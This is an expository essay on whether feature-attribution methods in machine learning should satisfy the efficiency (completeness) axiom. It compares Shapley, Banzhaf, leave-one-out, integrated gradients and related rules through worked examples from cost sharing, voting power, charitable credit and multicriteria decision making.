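# Should attribution methods satisfy the efficiency axiom? Dividing a function's value and measuring its change

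## What the efficiency axiom requires and what dropping it means

An attribution method takes a quantity that depends on several things and gives each one a number for its importance. In machine learning, the quantity is often one prediction of a model, and the things are the model's input features. For a model that scores loan applications, an attribution gives how much the applicant's income, age and existing debt each mattered to the score. The things can also be training examples, data sources or components of a model, as Liu, Lee and colleagues note in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026). With training examples, the quantity is usually the accuracy of the model trained on them.

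Many attribution methods satisfy the efficiency axiom, which requires the numbers they assign to a model's inputs to add up to the difference between its output and a reference output. If an applicant's score is 6 points above a reference score, the numbers for income, age and debt must total 6. The axiom comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players might divide what they produce together, and is unrelated to computational efficiency. Researchers who work on neural networks usually call it completeness. Other attribution methods violate the axiom, some by design, and researchers disagree about whether that is a flaw.

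### Baselines, value functions and marginal contributions

To measure a feature's importance, an analyst compares the prediction with what the model would output if the feature were absent. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the analyst replaces the absent feature's value with one from a baseline, which is a reference input x′ or a distribution of such inputs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a black image for object recognition networks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other common choices, including the all-zeros vector, the population average, a blurred image and random draws from the training data.

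Write f for the model, x for the input, N for the set of all n features and S for any subset of N. The value function v(S) is the output when only the members of S are present. Three definitions are common:

- v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest). The features in S keep their actual values and the others take theirs from one fixed baseline.
- v(S) = E[f(x_S, X′_rest)]. The others take values from a distribution of baselines, whatever values the features in S have, and v(S) is the average output.
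- v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The average runs only over inputs that agree with x on S, so correlations between features affect the result.

Under all three, v(N) is the actual prediction f(x). At the other end, v(∅) is the prediction for the baseline or an average prediction.

The marginal contribution of feature i to a set S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in v when i joins S. This change usually depends on S. For example, with f = x₁x₂, input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), adding x₁ to the empty set leaves the output at 0, while adding it when x₂ is present raises the output by 1. A method that reports one number per feature has to combine these changes.

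### The four axioms and the Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proved that exactly one way of combining them satisfies four conditions. Let φᵢ be the number that feature i receives.

- Efficiency: φ₁ + … + φₙ = v(N) − v(∅). The numbers sum to the whole change from baseline to prediction.
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ = φⱼ. Interchangeable features receive equal numbers.
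- Linearity: φᵢ(a·v + b·w) = a·φᵢ(v) + b·φᵢ(w). The attribution for a weighted sum of two value functions is the same weighted sum of their attributions.
- Null player: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S without i, then φᵢ = 0. A feature that never changes anything receives zero.

The rule that satisfies all four is the Shapley value:

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

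If the features arrive one at a time in random order and each receives the change in v when it arrives, the Shapley value of feature i is the average amount it receives over all n! orders. The fraction in the formula is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. In any single order, the successive changes take v from v(∅) to v(N), so they sum to v(N) − v(∅). The Shapley values are averages of these changes, so they have the same sum, as efficiency requires.

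The uniqueness proof, which Sarpong and Commey set out, uses efficiency in only one step. The proof starts with a value function that equals 1 when every member of a team T of features is present and 0 otherwise. The null-player axiom gives zero to every feature outside T, and symmetry gives equal amounts to the features inside. Efficiency then sets each of those amounts at 1/|T|, because they must sum to 1. Every value function with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of such team functions, so linearity extends the answer to all of them. Without efficiency, the argument still gives zero outside the team and equal amounts inside it, but it does not determine the size of those amounts.

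### One requirement under several names

In SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley-based methods, efficiency is called "local accuracy." *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes an explanation as a sum, g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. Local accuracy requires g to equal f(x) when every feature is present. Since φ₀ is the average prediction, v(∅), this is efficiency with v(∅) moved to the other side of the equation.

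Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output of a neural network and passes it back, layer by layer, to the input. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the "relevance" in every layer to sum to the output f(x), with no baseline prediction subtracted, and compare this to a conservation law. Lundberg and Lee include the method in their framework by treating it as a special case of DeepLIFT, another method that works backwards through the network, with all reference activations set to zero. DeepLIFT's version of the rule, "summation-to-delta", requires the contributions to sum to f(x) − f(x′).

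Bach and colleagues also warn that conservation alone guarantees neither a unique answer nor a meaningful one. Their counterexample divides a linear model's output in proportion to the absolute size of each term. If the terms are 5 and −2, the output is 3, and the rule assigns about 2.14 and 0.86. These shares sum to 3, but the second feature's share is positive even though the feature lowered the output. Assigning each feature its own term, 5 and −2, would also satisfy conservation.

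Integrated gradients reaches the same total through calculus. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes, and a gradient at the input alone can miss a real effect. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises with x until x = 1 and stays flat afterwards. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2 the output goes from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero. Their method therefore collects gradients along the whole straight line from baseline to input:

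IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average gradient for feature i along the line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from x′ to x. The product of the two, summed over all features, equals f(x) − f(x′) by the fundamental theorem of calculus for path integrals. In the example, the average gradient is one half and the change is 2, so the feature receives the full 1.

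Two methods can both satisfy completeness and still divide the total differently. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Sundararajan and colleagues report that integrated gradients gives everything to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line from baseline to input, while the Shapley value gives each feature one half. They call a preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective". Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is unique. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) supplies replacements for those claims, one of which derives the method from completeness, linearity, the null-player condition (which they call "dummy") and symmetric monotonicity.

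### What other rules become available

If efficiency goes and the other three axioms stay, many rules qualify. Those that matter most here are semivalues, weighted averages of marginal contributions whose weights depend only on the size of the set joined. The Banzhaf value weights every set equally:

βᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) gives this formula alongside Shapley's and notes that the Banzhaf values generally do not sum to v(N) − v(∅). According to *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021), efficiency is replaced by 2-efficiency, which requires that when two players merge into one, the merged player's value equals the sum of their separate values.

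The leave-one-out effect is simpler still. It uses one marginal contribution per feature, the drop in v when that feature leaves the full set:

LOOᵢ = v(N) − v(N∖{i})

In the team function from the uniqueness proof, each member of T receives 1/|T| under Shapley, 1/2^(|T|−1) under Banzhaf and 1 under leave-one-out. For a team of two, Shapley and Banzhaf both give one half. The two rules coincide whenever there are only two players, as *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) points out, so an example that shows a difference between them needs at least three.

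Two functions of three features, A and B, can both have v(∅) = 0 and v(N) = 6 but reach 6 under different conditions. A equals 6 if any feature is present, while B equals 6 only if all three are.

| | Shapley | Banzhaf | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: any feature is enough | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| B: all three are necessary | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 6, 6, 6 |

In A the first feature to arrive adds 6 and the later ones add nothing, while in B only the last arrival adds 6. Each feature arrives first in a third of the orders and last in a third, so its average contribution is 2 in both cases. For Banzhaf, each feature can join four sets: the empty set, two sets with one member and one set with two. Joining adds 6 only for the empty set in A and only for the two-member set in B, so the average is 6/4 in both cases.

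When one feature is removed, A stays at 6 and B falls to 0. The leave-one-out effects measure this difference, whereas the equal shares of 2 are the same for both functions. But the leave-one-out effects don't divide the total of 6 among the features, since they sum to 0 for A and 18 for B. The zeros for A also don't mean that its features are irrelevant, since removing all three lowers the output by 6.

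Banzhaf values violate efficiency here (they sum to 4.5), yet they are the same for A and B. A feature's only non-zero contribution comes from joining the empty set in A and the pair of other features in B, and Banzhaf weights those two sets equally, as Shapley does. Leave-one-out distinguishes A from B because it puts all its weight on the pair. So giving up efficiency does not by itself make a method sensitive to a particular difference.

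Banzhaf does reflect other differences that Shapley misses. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, compare two committees of the same size, one deciding by unanimity and the other by majority. The Shapley-Shubik index, which is the Shapley value for voting rules, gives each of n members 1/n in both committees, though intuitively a single member's power over the outcome differs. In the three-feature setting, majority rule corresponds to a function that equals 6 if at least two features are present. Shapley again gives each feature 2, while Banzhaf gives each 3, twice what it gives for B. Leave-one-out gives each 0, as it does for A.

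### Three separate choices

Arguments about efficiency are often mixed up with arguments about which quantity the attribution explains and which value function represents the absence of features. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) separates these questions. It describes 26 existing methods by how each method removes features, which model behaviour it explains and how it summarises a feature's influence. Efficiency, the requirement that the attributions sum to the total, is part of the third choice.

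SHAP and SAGE both use the Shapley value and satisfy efficiency, but they explain different quantities. SHAP explains one prediction and SAGE explains the model's loss over a whole dataset, so their attributions add up to different totals.

The choice of value function can change the attributions even more. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) considers the function y² on data with two features, x and y. In almost all the data, x is 1 and y is 1 or 2 with equal probability, but in one very rare case both are 5. The prediction for that case is 25 and the average prediction is about 2.5, which leaves 22.5 to divide. The conditional value function gives x and y 11.25 each because every data point with x = 5 also has y = 5. The model never uses x, and with a fixed baseline x receives zero. In the paper's test on diabetes data, a linear model used only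 three of ten features, but the conditional value function also gave non-zero attributions to the other seven.

Efficiency holds in both versions, so it doesn't explain why an unused feature gets credit. The null-player axiom also holds, but it assigns zero credit only to features that never change v, and under the conditional definition x changes v even though the model doesn't use it.

Changing the baseline has a similar effect. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that integrated gradients attributes 1/2 to each feature with baseline (0, 0), but 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂ with baseline (1, 0). The total is 1 in both cases. An analyst who has chosen the quantity, the baseline and the value function can still choose between Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out.

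### A share of a total or a capacity to change it

That remaining choice depends on what "importance" means. It can mean a feature's share of the 6 points, in which case the shares must add up to 6. It can also mean how far the output would move if the feature were different or absent. Those amounts need not add up to 6. In function B, for example, each of three features can remove all 6 points on its own.

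The study of voting has had the same ambiguity for decades. Felsenthal and Machover distinguish "P-power", a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that goes to the winners, from "I-power", a voter's influence over whether a proposal passes. In 1946 Lionel Penrose measured influence by how far a voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half when the others vote at random. Twice this excess is the Banzhaf measure, which John Banzhaf reinvented in the 1960s. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed their index in 1954 as a share in a prize. Felsenthal and Machover argue that later writers mixed up the two ideas and wrongly treated influence as something people can divide among themselves.

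Sundararajan and Najmi treat efficiency as part of framing the attribution problem, because they want to divide the entire difference between prediction and baseline. In *Axiomatization of an importance index for k-ary games*, Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche (2017) consider the axiom natural when players share a benefit. They see no justification for it when the aim is to measure how an attribute affects a decision maker's satisfaction, especially if more of the attribute can reduce satisfaction, as with room temperature.

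The formula alone does not determine which meaning applies. In 1977 Philip Straffin derived the Shapley-Shubik index as a measure of influence, under a different assumption about how voters behave. Felsenthal and Machover accept the derivation but object to the assumption, which in effect treats the voters as identical.

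## Splitting a total among its causes

Efficiency is least controversial where people must divide a fixed amount. If three towns build a reservoir together, their payments must cover the whole bill, and a rule that collects only 80% of it fails, however fair each payment looks. Economists who study cost sharing call this requirement budget balance. The Shapley value satisfies it when each participant either joins a project or stays out.

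In many projects each participant also chooses a quantity, such as how much water to draw. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a method for dividing the cost when these quantities vary continuously. It raises everybody's demand together from zero to its final level and charges each participant for the cost added as their own demand grows. In 2004 Eric Friedman proved that any rule must charge participants this way along some path from zero to the final demands, or average the charges over several such paths, if it divides the full cost, sets charges that add up across separate costs, and charges nothing to participants who don't affect the cost.

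Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, adapted this theory to explain why a quantity changed. Unlike cost sharing, their version compares two states of the world instead of starting from zero, and it allows negative shares, since an input can lower the result. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that integrated gradients is the Aumann-Shapley method applied to a model. SHAP likewise brought the Shapley value into machine learning.

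### A purchasing bill

Sun and Sundararajan's main example is a firm that buys a material abroad. Its spending is the amount it buys, times the price in foreign currency, times the exchange rate. Between two quarters, the amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12, and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5. Spending rises from 4·1·1 = 4 to 5·12·1.5 = 90, an increase of 86. The manufacturing department decides the amount, the procurement department negotiates the price, and nobody in the firm controls the exchange rate. The firm might want to know how much of the 86 to hold each department responsible for.

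One approach starts from the final state and sets a single factor back to its old value:

- With the old amount, spending would be 4·12·1.5 = 72, which is 18 lower.
- With the old price, it would be 5·1·1.5 = 7.5, which is 82.5 lower.
- With the old exchange rate, it would be 5·12·1 = 60, which is 30 lower.

These leave-one-out effects sum to 130.5, or 44.5 more than the increase. Changing one factor at a time from the initial state gives effects of 1, 44 and 2, which sum to only 47. The first total is too high and the second too low because the factors multiply. A higher price costs the firm more when it also buys more units at a worse exchange rate. The leave-one-out effects count that joint cost once for every factor involved, while the effects measured from the initial state omit it.

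The Shapley value averages each factor's contribution over the six orders in which the factors could have changed. The amount adds 1 if it changes first, 12 if it changes after the price alone, 1.5 if it changes after the exchange rate alone, and 18 if it changes last. It changes first in two of the orders, last in two, and in each of the middle positions once, so its share is (2 × 1 + 12 + 1.5 + 2 × 18) / 6 ≈ 8.58. The same calculation gives about 62.33 for the price and 15.08 for the exchange rate, and the three shares sum to 86.

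The Aumann-Shapley method gives the same shares here. Sun and Sundararajan prove that the two methods agree when the function is a sum of products, none of which repeats a variable, plus any terms that each depend on one variable. They also prove that the methods can disagree for every other function. The function min(x₁, x₂), for which integrated gradients and Shapley gave different answers above, is outside that class. Within the class, only one method satisfies all their axioms, so a firm that accepts the axioms must use that method.

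The figure of 82.5 correctly measures what the firm would have saved if the price had stayed at 1. But the firm cannot blame procurement for 82.5, manufacturing for 18 and the currency for 30, because these amounts add up to 130.5 and spending rose by only 86.

### The case for efficiency

Sun and Sundararajan object to the total of 130.5 mainly because it is difficult to interpret in practice. Efficient shares are all parts of the same 86, so a manager can add the two departments' shares, compare them with the currency's share or state any of them as a percentage. They also make different kinds of quantities comparable, because they express both a change in units bought and a change in an exchange rate as amounts of money.

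Investment analysts face a similar problem when a portfolio performs differently from a benchmark. The difference can come from how much the manager put into each class of assets or from which assets they chose within each class. The standard method calculates both effects and adds a third term, the product of the two changes, so that the figures add up to the whole difference. According to Sun and Sundararajan, this term is necessary for completeness but yields no insight. Their method splits it between the two causes.

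In machine learning, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn argue that completeness gives the size of an attribution a clear meaning. Under completeness, an attribution of −3 means that the feature contributed −3 to the change in the function's value between baseline and input. A heat map without completeness might show which pixels matter more than others, but the size of its numbers has no fixed interpretation.

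Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier go further in *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025), which has a section titled "Efficiency is all you need". They recommend that an analyst first choose a quantity worth studying, such as a prediction or the variance of a model's output, then a value function for which v(N) equals that quantity, and only then a rule for dividing it. They consider efficiency the critical property of the rule because it relates the attributions to the chosen quantity. They think the other Shapley axioms do little to justify an explanation. They suggest that SHAP became popular mainly because it decomposes a prediction, and less because of how the Shapley value averages contributions.

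This argument is strong for anyone who wants a decomposition. It is weaker as an argument about explanation in general, because an attribution can relate to the chosen quantity without summing to it. The leave-one-out effect of 82.5, for example, is also a precise statement about the firm's spending of 90. Efficiency constrains only the sum of the attributions, so it cannot make any single one informative. Researchers in multicriteria decision making reject the axiom for their purposes, and those who study the internal parts of neural networks disagree about it.

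### Many rules are efficient

Il Idrissi and colleagues describe two large families of rules that all satisfy efficiency, and they do not claim that efficiency leads to the Shapley value.

The Weber set generalises the idea of random arrival. Shapley gives every order of arrival the same probability, but an analyst can choose any probabilities. Suppose three features arrive in the order 2, 3, 1. They receive

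[v({2}) − v(∅)] + [v({2,3}) − v({2})] + [v({1,2,3}) − v({2,3})].

This sum telescopes because each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves v({1,2,3}) − v(∅). The argument that shows the Shapley value is efficient therefore works for any choice of probabilities. In 2020, Frye and colleagues used this freedom to choose probabilities that reflect what an analyst already knows about cause and effect among the features.

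The Harsanyi set consists of rules that divide "dividends" among the causes. A group's dividend is the change in value its members produce together, minus the dividends of all its smaller subgroups. In the purchasing example, the amount alone has a dividend of 1, the price 44 and the exchange rate 2. Amount and price together raise spending by 56, from 4 to 60, and subtracting 1 and 44 leaves a dividend of 11 for the pair. The dividend is 0.5 for amount and exchange rate, 22 for price and exchange rate, and 5.5 for all three. The seven dividends sum to 86. A rule in the Harsanyi set divides each dividend among the members of its group in any non-negative proportions that sum to 1, so the full 86 is distributed. The Shapley value always divides each dividend equally. The amount then receives 1 + 11/2 + 0.5/2 + 5.5/3, which is again 8.58.

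These families leave a lot of room. With suitable probabilities over orders, the amount's share of the 86 can be anything from 1 to 18. Simpler efficient rules produce still other answers:

| Rule | Amount | Price | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 8.58 | 62.33 | 15.08 |
| Amount changes first, then price, then rate | 1 | 55 | 30 |
| Rate changes first, then price, then amount | 18 | 66 | 2 |
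| Equal division | 28.67 | 28.67 | 28.67 |
| In proportion to each factor's effect alone | 1.83 | 80.51 | 3.66 |

Every row sums to 86, up to rounding. Equal division uses only the number of factors. The proportional rule looks sensible here, but *ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can give extreme values when effects have opposite signs. In its example, one feature alone raises the output by 10, another alone lowers it by 9, and together they raise it by 15. The individual effects sum to 1, so the rule multiplies both by 15 and reports 150 and −135. These sum to 15, as efficiency requires, and so do the Shapley values, 17 and −2.

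ESENSC, the rule that Hiraki and colleagues propose instead, averages each feature's effect when added to the empty set and its effect when removed from the full set. The averages usually don't sum to the total, so the method spreads the difference equally over the features for which either effect is nonzero. In the purchasing example, the averages are 9.5, 63.25 and 16. Their sum exceeds the total of 86 by 2.75, and subtracting a third of the excess from each gives exactly the Shapley values.

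ESENSC is attractive because it requires computing v for at most 2n + 2 sets of features, while exact Shapley values require all 2ⁿ. With 16 features, that means 34 sets instead of 65,536. Hiraki and colleagues tested ESENSC on California house prices with a neural network and a model built from decision trees, adding artificial features to the original eight. It stayed close to exact SHAP in both the size and the ranking of the attributions, while proportional rules deviated by large and erratic amounts.

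ESENSC also has a uniqueness theorem. For n ≥ 4 features, it is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, the null-player property, two conditions about comparing features and splitting pairwise interactions, and a requirement that the answer depend on the values of at most 2n + 2 sets. Someone who finds that limit reasonable therefore has an axiomatic argument for ESENSC, just as someone who accepts linearity and symmetry has one for Shapley.

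With four features, the two rules can give different attributions. Suppose the output rises by 12 if features 1, 2 and 3 are all present, and by a further 1 whenever feature 4 is present. The total is 13, and Shapley divides it as 4, 4, 4 and 1. The ESENSC averages are 6, 6, 6 and 1, which sum to 19, so the method subtracts 1.5 from each feature and reports 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 and −0.5. This subtraction restores the correct total but gives feature 4 the wrong sign, since feature 4 raises the output by 1 in every situation. Hiraki and colleagues prove that, when at least one of the two effects is non-zero for every feature, the rules can differ only because of interactions among three or more features, such as the one among features 1, 2 and 3 here.

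Sometimes a different efficient rule improves on Shapley. Il Idrissi and colleagues take the model X₁ + X₂ and add a third feature, X₃, which the model never uses but which has a correlation of ρ with X₁. They divide the variance of the output, scaled to 1. With ρ = 0.8, Shapley assigns 0.34 to X₁, 0.5 to X₂ and 0.16 to X₃, while proportional marginal effects assigns 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The choice of rule therefore determines whether an irrelevant feature appears to matter in this example, although Il Idrissi and colleagues say elsewhere that it matters less than the choice of value function, and that no rule can correct a badly chosen one.

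### What completeness adds to integrated gradients

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn derive integrated gradients from several lists of axioms, and all but one include completeness. Their first derivation combines it with linearity, the null-player condition and a rule against negative attributions when the output never falls on the way from baseline to input. The only methods that satisfy all four are those that follow a path from baseline to input along which no feature reverses direction, and averages of such methods. The straight line used by integrated gradients is the only single path that treats interchangeable features alike and gives the same answer whatever units the features are measured in, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit.

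Another list of axioms includes proportionality, which requires each input's attribution to be proportional to the input's size when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. This suits investors who put money into a common fund, since their dollars are interchangeable. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems less natural for the features of a model.

The role of completeness is clearest in the list with symmetric monotonicity. That axiom says that if one feature's gradient is never larger than another's anywhere between baseline and input, its attribution per unit of change must not be larger either, even if the two features belong to different models. Multiplying each change by the gradient at the final state, which gave 18, 82.5 and 30 for the purchasing bill, satisfies this axiom along with linearity and the null-player condition. So does using the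 gradients at the initial state, which gives 1, 44 and 2, and so does doubling every integrated gradient. Completeness rules out all of these and leaves only the method that averages gradients evenly along the line.

The derivation that omits completeness begins with products of powers. Suppose the function is u¹⁰⁰ × w, where u and w are the distances of two features from their baselines and both equal 2, so the change to explain is 2¹⁰¹. Integrated gradients gives the first feature 100/101 of this change and the second 1/101, in proportion to the exponents, while Shapley gives each feature half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn assume the proportional split and extend it to other functions through a continuity condition. The proportional shares sum to 1, so the assumption implicitly includes completeness.

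Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that one attribution method is best everywhere, and they recommend looking at the less common axioms to decide where integrated gradients is suitable.

### Correct sums and misleading explanations

The total itself depends on the baseline. Suppose the firm compares its latest quarter with one in which the price had already reached 12 but the amount was still 4 and the exchange rate 1. Spending then rose from 48 to 90, so the total to divide is only 42. The price's share is 0, the amount's is 15 and the exchange rate's is 27. The amount's share has risen from 8.58 to 15, even though the latest quarter's figures are the same.

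The firm can compare with a real earlier quarter, but an image classifier usually has no earlier state, and a black image is only a conventional baseline. Integrated gradients multiplies each feature's average gradient by that feature's change from the baseline, so with a black baseline, a black pixel receives zero attribution even if the model relies on its being black. The remaining attributions still sum to the full difference in output.

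An attribution also depends on the choice of variables. Sun and Sundararajan describe an advertiser who pays for clicks on search pages and on ordinary websites. The search price rises from $1 to $2, with 100 clicks in both periods. The website price rises from 1 cent to 2 cents, while clicks rise from 100 to 10,000. Total spending rises from $101 to $400. Because most clicks now come from the cheaper websites, the average price per click falls from about 50 cents to 4 cents, even though both prices doubled.

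If the advertiser divides the $299 increase between total clicks and average price, Shapley assigns about +$2,696 to clicks and −$2,397 to price. If the advertiser treats the two markets separately and adds the results, clicks receive $148.50 and prices $150.50. Both versions are complete, but prices get a negative contribution in the first and a positive one in the second. Sun and Sundararajan prefer the second because both prices went up.

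Completeness provides a useful numerical check. Software usually can't calculate the integral in integrated gradients exactly, so it averages the gradient at points along the line. Any gap between the sum of the calculated attributions and f(x) − f(x′) reveals an error in the approximation. For the purchasing bill, evaluating the gradient only at the final state gives a sum that is off by 44.5. Evaluating it only at the midpoint gives a sum of about 84.6, which is off by 1.4, and using two evenly spaced points reduces the gap to 0.34.

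The gap can be small even when the attributions are wrong, because errors for different features can have opposite signs and cancel in the sum. More importantly, Sun and Sundararajan show that completeness holds exactly for every smooth path between the same two points, using the same theorem that proves it for the straight line. Accurate integration therefore leaves no gap even if the path is strange, the baseline is unsuitable or the choice of variables is misleading, so the check can reveal errors in the calculation but not a poor explanation.

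### Shared credit or counterfactual effect

A similar disagreement exists about how to credit people who try to do good together. In *Doing Good Better*, quoted in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, William MacAskill measures the good a person does by the difference between what happens because of their actions and what would have happened anyway. This counterfactual effect is the leave-one-out effect with people in place of features.

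Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues for dividing the credit instead. Alice and Bob each have $1,000. They can jointly fund project P, which needs the full $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. Neither can fund P alone, so if they fund it together, each has a counterfactual effect of 15, and the sum is 30. If they fund separate projects, each has an effect of 10. Two people who compare 15 with 10 choose P and produce 15 in total, when they could have produced 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for P and 10 each for the separate projects, so comparing those values would lead them to choose the separate projects.

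Counterfactual effects can also be too small. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently at about the same time. If either had not, the other still would have, so each has a counterfactual effect of zero. Sempere splits the credit equally between them.

Derek Parfit had attacked shared credit decades earlier, calling it the "share-of-the-total" view. Carter's *Dilemmas* illustrates the view with two friends who save 100 lives together and claim 50 each. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, Parfit (1984) argued that people should look at the difference an act makes compared with the alternatives. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) defends his position with one of his cases. Four people can save 100 lives, but only if all four take part, and one of them could instead save 50 others alone. Each person's equal share of the joint rescue is 25, so someone who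 maximises their share leaves to save the 50, and the total saved falls from 100 to 50.

The example is a clearer objection to equal shares than to the Shapley value. When Sempere divides credit between charities, he takes account of what each would otherwise have done. On that basis, the person with the alternative can save 50 lives alone, the other three can save none without that person, and all four together can save 100. The Shapley value gives 62.5 to the person with the alternative and 12.5 to each of the others, so that person gets more credit by joining than the 50 from acting alone.

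Redundant work causes more trouble for Sempere's proposal. Suppose a donor can give $5,000 to a charity that will save three lives with it, but another donor will fund the same work anyway and the charity cannot use more. The donor could instead use the money to save one life that nobody else will save. Duplicating the other donor's gift gives a Shapley value of 1.5, half of the three lives, while saving the one life gives 1. A donor who maximises Shapley value therefore duplicates the gift, and three people survive instead of four. This case contradicts Sempere's informal proof that people who each maximise Shapley value per dollar also maximise the total.

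Shared credit also depends on how one counts the participants. In another of Sempere's examples, an Indian state vaccinates 3 million people, and reminders from a charity bring in 500,000 more. The charity's Shapley value is 250,000 people if the government counts as one participant, but only about 45,000 if the government counts as ten separate bodies, all of them necessary. The reminders' counterfactual effect is 500,000 people in both cases.

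Parfit's approach is the better guide for one person whose choice won't change what others do, because it compares the actual outcomes of the available options. It helps Alice and Bob less, because if each will fund P whatever happens, the other does best by funding P too, so both can reason correctly and still end up with a total of 15. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* replies that joining is the right choice when others will join regardless. That is true for each person separately, but the pair would do better to agree on a plan in advance. They can find that plan by comparing the totals of 15 and 20, without dividing the credit.

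A total has to be divided when there is something to hand out. The philosopher Leif Wenar objected to the claim that a donor who pays for a bed net has saved a child's life, because the net's inventors and the mother who decided to use it also contributed. The 2026 essay treats this as the mistake Parfit identified. A reader's comment on the essay suggests that Wenar was talking about assigning credit from a fixed total, while Parfit was looking for a rule for making decisions. A foundation awarding a single prize for the child's survival would need shares for the donor, the inventors and the mother that add up to the prize. The donor deciding whether to pay for another net would still need to know whether a child would die without it.

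## Measuring how far an input can move the output

In multicriteria decision making, an analyst builds a numerical model of how satisfied a person would be with alternatives that differ in several attributes, such as offices that vary in temperature, lighting and chairs. The analyst then wants to know which attributes matter most, perhaps to check the model against the person's own opinion or to drop attributes that hardly matter. Grabisch, Labreuche and Ridaoui (2019), in *On importance indices in multicriteria decision making*, argue that the efficiency axiom has no convincing interpretation here, since there is no bill or prize to divide, and they develop importance indices that do without it.

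They reason that an attribute's influence is visible only through changes in the output, so its importance should be the amount of change it produces. That amount may depend on the values of the other attributes, so the index should average over them.

### When the highest settings are not the best

Suppose each attribute has levels from 0 to some maximum, and u(x) is a person's satisfaction with alternative x. Classical efficiency would require the importance indices to sum to u(top) − u(bottom), where top has every attribute at its highest level and bottom has every attribute at 0.

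In the office example, the top alternative is the hottest room with the strongest light and the most comfortable chair. But the ideal temperature is around 22°C, very strong light is bad for the eyes, and an employee might fall asleep in a chair that is too comfortable. Satisfaction is therefore close to its minimum at both the top and bottom alternatives, so efficient indices would have to sum to roughly zero. Any positive index would need a negative one to cancel it, although all three attributes can make the office unpleasant.

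*Axiomatization of an importance index for Generalized Additive Independence models* (Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche, 2017) gives a smaller example. Three attributes each have levels 0, 1 and 2, and satisfaction is 1 at (2, 1, 1) and 0 everywhere else. Raising the first attribute never lowers satisfaction and sometimes increases it, so its index should be positive. Raising the second from 0 to 1 can increase satisfaction, but raising it again to 2 cancels the gain, so its net effect is zero. The same is true of the third. The indices then have a positive sum, although u(top) − u(bottom) is 0.

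The objection is weaker when satisfaction rises with every attribute. The top alternative is then the best possible one, and Grabisch and colleagues accept that expressing importance as a percentage of its score may be meaningful.

### Signed and absolute variation

The indices are easiest to define for a function f whose inputs each run from 0 to 1:

- Signed index: ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ dx, the average rate at which f changes with input i, over all combinations of inputs.
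- Absolute index: ∫ |∂f/∂xᵢ| dx, the same average with every change counted as positive.

An example is the function f = 4x₁(1 − x₁) + 0.5x₂. As x₁ goes from 0 to 1, the first term rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 0. As x₂ goes from 0 to 1, the second term rises steadily from 0 to 0.5. The output is therefore 0 at (0, 0) and 0.5 at (1, 1).

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0 | 0.5 |
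| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0.5 |
| Signed index | 0 | 0.5 |
| Absolute index | 2 | 0.5 |

The absolute index reverses the ranking, because x₁ moves the output up by 1 and down by 1. Leave-one-out effects also give x₁ zero, because they compare the same two ends of its range. They need not sum to the total, so efficiency isn't the reason x₁ gets zero in the other rows.

Rescaling the absolute indices to satisfy efficiency does not turn them into contributions. Multiplying both by 0.2 gives 0.4 and 0.1, which sum to 0.5 as efficiency requires, but x₁ did not contribute 0.4 of the rise from 0 to 0.5. In the office example, where the total is about zero, the same rescaling would shrink every index to about zero.

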